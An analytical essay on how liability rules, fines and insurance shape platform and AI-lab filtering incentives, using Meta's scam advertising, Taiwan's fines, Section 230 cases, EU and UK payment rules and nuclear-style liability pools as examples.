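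If Meta had to repay its users' losses, each scam it stopped would reduce the amount it owed. Meta calculated that repayment rules in Europe and Britain could cost it up to $9.3 billion. It also estimated that verifying every advertiser worldwide would cost at most about $9.9 billion, including lost revenue. Verification would not have prevented all the losses, so it might still have cost more than it saved, but Meta would have had to consider it seriously.

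### Taiwan's threat

In 2023, after a sharp rise in ads for investment scams, Taiwan passed a law requiring platforms to verify the advertisers of financial products. Regulators also told Meta to respond to fraud reports within 24 hours. They gave Meta more time when it asked, but were not satisfied with its progress. In 2024, they extended verification to all advertisers and told Meta that they would fine it $180,000 for each unverified scam ad it ran.

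Ads that broke Meta's rules on false advertising or banned products brought in $342 million a year in Taiwan, about 18% of its ad revenue there. Fines for 1,900 ads would have equalled that income, and fines for about 10,600 would have equalled all of Meta's ad revenue in Taiwan. Staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's profits there and that leaving would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta hurried to verify its advertisers before the deadlines.

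Taiwan's digital ministry later told Reuters that its stricter rules had cut ads for investment scams by 96% and ads that impersonated someone by 94%. In 2025, Taiwan fined Meta only about $590,000, for four violations. The total was probably small because the threatened penalties were so large that the government seldom had to impose them. Lax monitoring is a less likely explanation, since Taiwan had built its own AI system to scan ads on Meta's platforms and a website where citizens could report them.

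Meta's own tests found a much smaller fall, of up to 29%. Both figures could be right, because the ministry counted two kinds of scam, while Meta counted scam ads in general. If those two kinds made up about 30% of the total and nothing else changed, a 95% fall in them would reduce the total by about 29%. The ministry's figures also cover a longer period and several measures, so verification probably caused only part of the fall it reported.

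The fine, as Meta's staff described it, applied to scam ads from unverified advertisers. Once a fraudster passes the identity check with forged documents, Meta no longer faces that fine for the fraudster's ads, and its ordinary incentives apply again.

Regulators in Hong Kong made no comparable threat. Meta's staff helped them draft a voluntary "anti-scam charter", and a lobbyist wrote to colleagues in July 2025 that the final wording "does not introduce new commitments". The regulators told Reuters that verification was one of many ways to protect investors and that they had no authority to require it.

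### Where the blocked ads went

Taiwan's success came partly from shifting fraudulent ads to other countries. Advertisers on Meta can choose several countries at once, and the system decides how to divide their budget. Suppose a fraudster budgets $3,000 for an ad in Taiwan and two other countries, and $1,000 would normally go to each. If Meta blocks the ad in Taiwan, the system can spend the whole budget in the other two. Users there see the ad 50% more often, and Meta still gets its $3,000.

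In a March 2025 document, Meta's staff wrote that revenue from ads blocked in Taiwan was "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries". A national fine can therefore make a scam unprofitable for Meta in one country while costing it little overall.

Rerouting scam ads could also lead more countries to regulate them. In briefing notes for Zuckerberg, staff warned that regulators in the countries receiving the extra scams would probably crack down as well, though Reuters could not establish whether he saw the notes. If enough large markets required verification, Meta would have few places left to send the ads, and a single worldwide rule might become simpler than different rules for different countries.

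### What American law protects

In the United States, the main obstacle to liability is Section 230, a 1996 law under which courts don't treat a platform as the publisher of what other people post. On the same day in March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court in northern California applied it to two cases about fake investment ads and reached opposite results.

The rulings differed because the plaintiffs accused Meta of different things. In *Suddeth*, two financial advisers impersonated by fraudsters argued that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads. Seeborg ruled that Section 230 protected Meta from this claim, because the scammers alone had chosen the false message. In *Bouck*, investors argued that Meta's AI tool had written some of the text and made some of the images. He ruled that Section 230 did not protect Meta's own creations.

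Meta also said in *Bouck* that software had reviewed the ads, so no person had taken the "cursory look" that would have aroused suspicion. Seeborg answered that Meta had chosen to rely on software and could not use that choice to plead ignorance. The law professor Eric Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, thought this answer too superficial for the hard question of when a machine "knows" something. If a filter's high fraud score counts as the company's knowledge, a platform that keeps a suspected fraudster takes a legal risk, but it also has a reason not to calculate the score.

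The investors' victory lasted until June, when Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* because federal securities law bars this kind of claim under state law. He reasoned that if Meta had helped write the ads, the case was about false statements that led people to buy shares. The advisers in *Suddeth* tried again, but conceded that the impersonation had happened only in private WhatsApp chats, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*. At an August hearing, the judge called Meta's arguments "very compelling", according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*.

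Still, the reasoning in *Bouck* could matter beyond advertising. Goldman notes that the ruling can be read to mean that Section 230 hardly applies to new material from generative AI. AI labs would then have less protection than social networks, since a chatbot's answers are not another user's posts. Meta could also avoid liability under *Bouck* by stopping its AI from improving suspicious ads while continuing to run them.

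### Suits over what Meta told its users

Public authorities and consumer groups have tried to get around Section 230 by focusing on Meta's own conduct. The US Virgin Islands sued in December 2025, alleging that Meta had "charged fraudsters extra for the right to advertise scams", according to The Next Web's *Meta projected $16 billion in scam ad revenue* (2026). Santa Clara County, California, sued in May 2026. It wants penalties, a court order to change Meta's practices, and restitution for people who lost money, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sued by California County Over ‘Scam’ Advertisements* (2026).

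In October, Rhode Island became the first state to sue Meta over scam ads. It accuses Meta of telling the public that it worked to prevent such ads while helping advertisers design them and target the people most likely to respond (Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*). The state also wants Meta to hand over its gains (Horwitz and Paul, 2026, *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*). That remedy fits the problem well because it takes away the income that rewards a loose filter. Meta called the suit "unfounded" and said it ignored the company's work against scams.

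The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, sued Meta in Washington, D.C. In June, Meta asked the court to dismiss the case, citing Section 230 and its terms of service, which "make no guarantees" that its products will always be safe. In the Federation's own account, *Meta's Response to CFA's Lawsuit*, Winters (2026) objects that users accept these terms by ticking a small box and that Meta can change them at any time. In July, the Federation told the court that Section 230 does not give Meta "sweeping immunity", according to MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026).

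Meta's defence shows a weakness in lawsuits over deception. A company can avoid misleading its users either by filtering more or by promising less. If these suits succeed, the cheapest response may be to claim less on the safety page and leave the filter's threshold unchanged.

Penalties can nevertheless grow far beyond the $1 billion that Meta expected. In the privacy case that led to New Mexico's $25 billion order, the jury found more than 43 million violations, so the penalty was about $580 per violation. Meta's shares rose 2% after the announcement, the Associated Press reported, which may mean that investors don't expect the company to pay the full amount. Meta said the state's approach made it "all but impossible" to do business there, and it could choose to leave a small market. In 2023, it blocked news on its platforms in Canada rather than pay publishers under a new law.

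Lawsuits are also slow. Australia's consumer regulator sued Meta in March 2022 over cryptocurrency scams that used the faces of well-known Australians, and it was still pursuing the case in April 2026. A platform can earn money from a loose filter in the meantime, and the managers who set the threshold may have left before the company pays any penalty.

A bipartisan bill introduced in the US Senate in February 2026 would create a more direct duty. The *Safeguarding Consumers from Advertising Misconduct Act* (2026), or SCAM Act, would make platforms verify advertisers and take reasonable steps against fraudulent ads. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general could enforce it. *Congress Targets Scam Ads on Social Platforms*, an analysis by the law firm Fox Rothschild, explains that the bill regulates the sale of ads rather than users' speech to avoid a direct conflict with Section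 230. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

A "reasonable steps" standard would leave much to the courts. A judge might have to decide whether a platform may keep an advertiser that its own system rates as 80% likely to be fraudulent.

### When the bank pays first

Since October 2024, Britain has required banks and other payment firms to reimburse most customers whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The firm that sent the money and the firm that received it each pay half.

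Reimbursement protects victims, but it does little to change the filter that let the scam through. A British regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54% of payment-scam losses in 2023, yet platforms contribute nothing to the reimbursement. Banks can't change Meta's threshold, so they have to delay or refuse suspicious payments, which also affects honest customers. In March 2026, the government published a strategy to shift more responsibility to technology companies, but critics said it lacked substantial obligations, according to The Record's *Meta says it culled millions of scam ads*.

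Under EU payment rules agreed in November 2025, a bank that has reimbursed a defrauded customer will be able to recover the money from a platform that knew about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it (Linklaters, *PSD3 breakthrough EU legislators agree payments regulation reforms*). The law firm Freshfields notes that negotiators discussed wider liability for technology companies but left it out. The European Parliament's economic committee approved the rules in May 2026 (MLex, *Revised EU payment services rules formally approved by lawmakers*, 2026), and the law firm Morrison Foerster expects them to take effect in late 2027 (*PSD3 and the Payment Services Regulation*).

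The EU rule could reduce the imbalance in complaints that makes filters drift toward permissiveness. Individual victims seldom report the ad that deceived them, and Meta has ignored many who reported scams. A bank sees many victims of the same scam and will have a financial reason to report it. But the platform owes nothing for losses that occur before it learns of the fraud, so a scam that runs for two days and disappears may cost the platform nothing.

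Each rule gives the platform a reason to do something slightly different:

| Rule | When the platform pays | Cheapest way to avoid paying |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's fine | It runs a scam ad from an unverified advertiser | Verify advertisers |
| American suits over deception | It misled people about its safety work | Filter more, or promise less |
| SCAM Act, if Congress passes it | It failed to take reasonable steps | Do what a court would accept as reasonable |
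| EU payment rules | It left fraudulent content up after learning of it | Act quickly on reports |
| British reimbursement | Never | Nothing |

### Laws that made platforms block too much

A builder that pays for false negatives but not for false positives has a reason to block too much. Earlier laws show that this can happen, though not always on the scale critics predicted.

In 2018, Congress removed part of Section 230's protection for websites that facilitate prostitution or sex trafficking. Within days of the vote, the classified-ads site Craigslist closed its entire personals section, including ads from people looking for a date. By 2021, federal prosecutors had used the law's new criminal provision only once, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. As in Taiwan, the threat of liability was enough to change behaviour, but here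 it also led to the exclusion of honest users.

Copyright law creates a similar pressure. An American platform is safe from most copyright claims if it promptly removes material after a complaint, so rejecting a complaint is riskier than accepting it. In 2016, Jennifer Urban and two colleagues examined a sample from 108 million removal requests, mostly to Google's search engine. Nearly 30% were of questionable validity, and in another 4% the material was plainly not the work that the sender claimed to own. The study counted requests rather than removals, but a platform that obeyed all of them would have blocked a lot of lawful material.

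Germany's experience was milder. A 2017 law threatened social networks with fines of up to €50 million if they systematically failed to remove illegal posts, and critics expected them to delete almost anything users reported. In the first half of 2018, YouTube removed 27% of the items reported under the law and Twitter removed about 11%. Some of the removed posts may have been lawful, but the companies clearly weren't deleting everything reported. Fining systematic failures rather than single mistakes may have helped prevent that.

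Lawmakers can also make wrongful blocks more expensive for the builder. In the earlier invented example, full liability for harm pushed the builder's threshold well below 9.1%, the best threshold for society. If the builder also had to compensate honest advertisers for their losses from wrongful blocks, it would choose a threshold of about 9.3%.

It also helps if a false positive is easy to correct. A company that verifies advertisers for Google told Meta it would charge at least $20 per advertiser. An honest shop loses some time if it has to prove its identity, but it may lose its business if a classifier bans it. A heavy fine for skipping an identity check is therefore less likely to hurt honest people than an equally heavy fine for every fraud a classifier misses.

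### Harms that nobody can trace

A victim who wants compensation has to connect the loss to a particular filter. A scam may begin with an ad on Facebook, continue in a WhatsApp group and end with a transfer to a cryptocurrency exchange. Each company can argue that another should have stopped it. The advisers in *Suddeth* weakened their case by saying that the impersonation happened in the encrypted chats.

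The problem is worse for AI labs. Someone planning an attack could ask one lab's model about chemistry, use another's to fix some code and find the rest in a library. If a lab deletes conversations after 30 days and the attack happens six months later, the evidence may be gone. Even with complete records, the lab could argue that the attacker would have managed without its help.

Courts have occasionally divided the cost of harm that can't be traced to one company. In 1980, California's Supreme Court let women whose mothers had taken a harmful drug sue its manufacturers in proportion to their market shares, since few could prove which company had made the pills. Those companies sold the same drug, but AI filters differ, so under this rule a lab with a strict filter would pay as much as an equally large lab with a loose one. If a lab tightened its filter, most of the savings would go to its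 competitors.

Taiwan avoided the problem by fining Meta for the ad instead of the damage. A government could similarly fine an AI lab for each dangerous request that gets past its filter in a random test. The lab would then pay for a weak filter before anyone got hurt, and no victim would have to prove where an attacker had found help.

### Catastrophes and insurance

Some harms would cost more than any company could pay. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2022 that the Covid-19 pandemic would cost the world economy $13.8 trillion in lost output by the end of 2024. Meta's market value in October 2026 was $1.8 trillion, and a company's value would fall quickly if it had helped to cause a pandemic.

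Compulsory insurance could help, because an insurer has its own money at stake and can charge more for a loose filter. It would also want to test the filter before setting the price. But an insurer is exposed to losses only up to the policy limit. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and its yearly probability is 1 in 10,000 with a strict filter and 1 in 1,000 with a loose one. The loose filter adds $900 million a year in expected harm. If the policy covers only the first $10 billion, the loose filter adds only $9 million a year to the insurer's expected costs. A lab that earned an extra $50 million a year from the loose filter would pay the higher premium and keep the filter loose.

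Insurers would also struggle to estimate those probabilities, since there are no past catastrophes of this kind to learn from. If they charged every lab the same premium, insurance would weaken the incentive to be careful, because the insurer would pay for the lab's mistakes.

The American nuclear liability system is a partial model for AI labs. Each reactor site carries about $500 million of private insurance, and after a larger accident all the operators have to contribute to a shared pool, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a reason to care about the others' safety as well as its own. AI labs in such a pool might insist on testing one another's filters, although they might also use the tests to learn each other's secrets. The nuclear law also limits what operators owe beyond the pool, so it doesn't solve the problem of the largest accidents.

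The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed making labs pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. When an AI system does moderate harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, a court would add punitive damages to reflect the larger danger. This would give labs a reason to prevent catastrophes whose damages they could never pay, but only if smaller accidents come first and courts can recognise that they could have been catastrophic.

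### Why armies seldom pay

Liability has the least influence on military targeting. The United States allows people to sue it for many kinds of negligence, but not for the military's combat activities in wartime or for claims that arise in a foreign country. Both exceptions would apply to claims by the families of the children killed in Minab. Israeli law also exempts the state from liability for acts of war.

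The US military can make voluntary condolence payments to the families of civilians it kills, and Congress has authorised $3 million a year for them. Because the payments are optional and small, they give commanders almost no financial reason to raise a threshold or slow a review.

Suing the supplier is not much easier. American courts have extended some of the military's legal protection to contractors that work under its command in combat, and a software company can argue that an officer made the final decision. There are good reasons to keep judges from second-guessing every strike during a war, but these protections make it unlikely that either the army or its supplier will pay damages when a permissive filter allows a strike that kills civilians.
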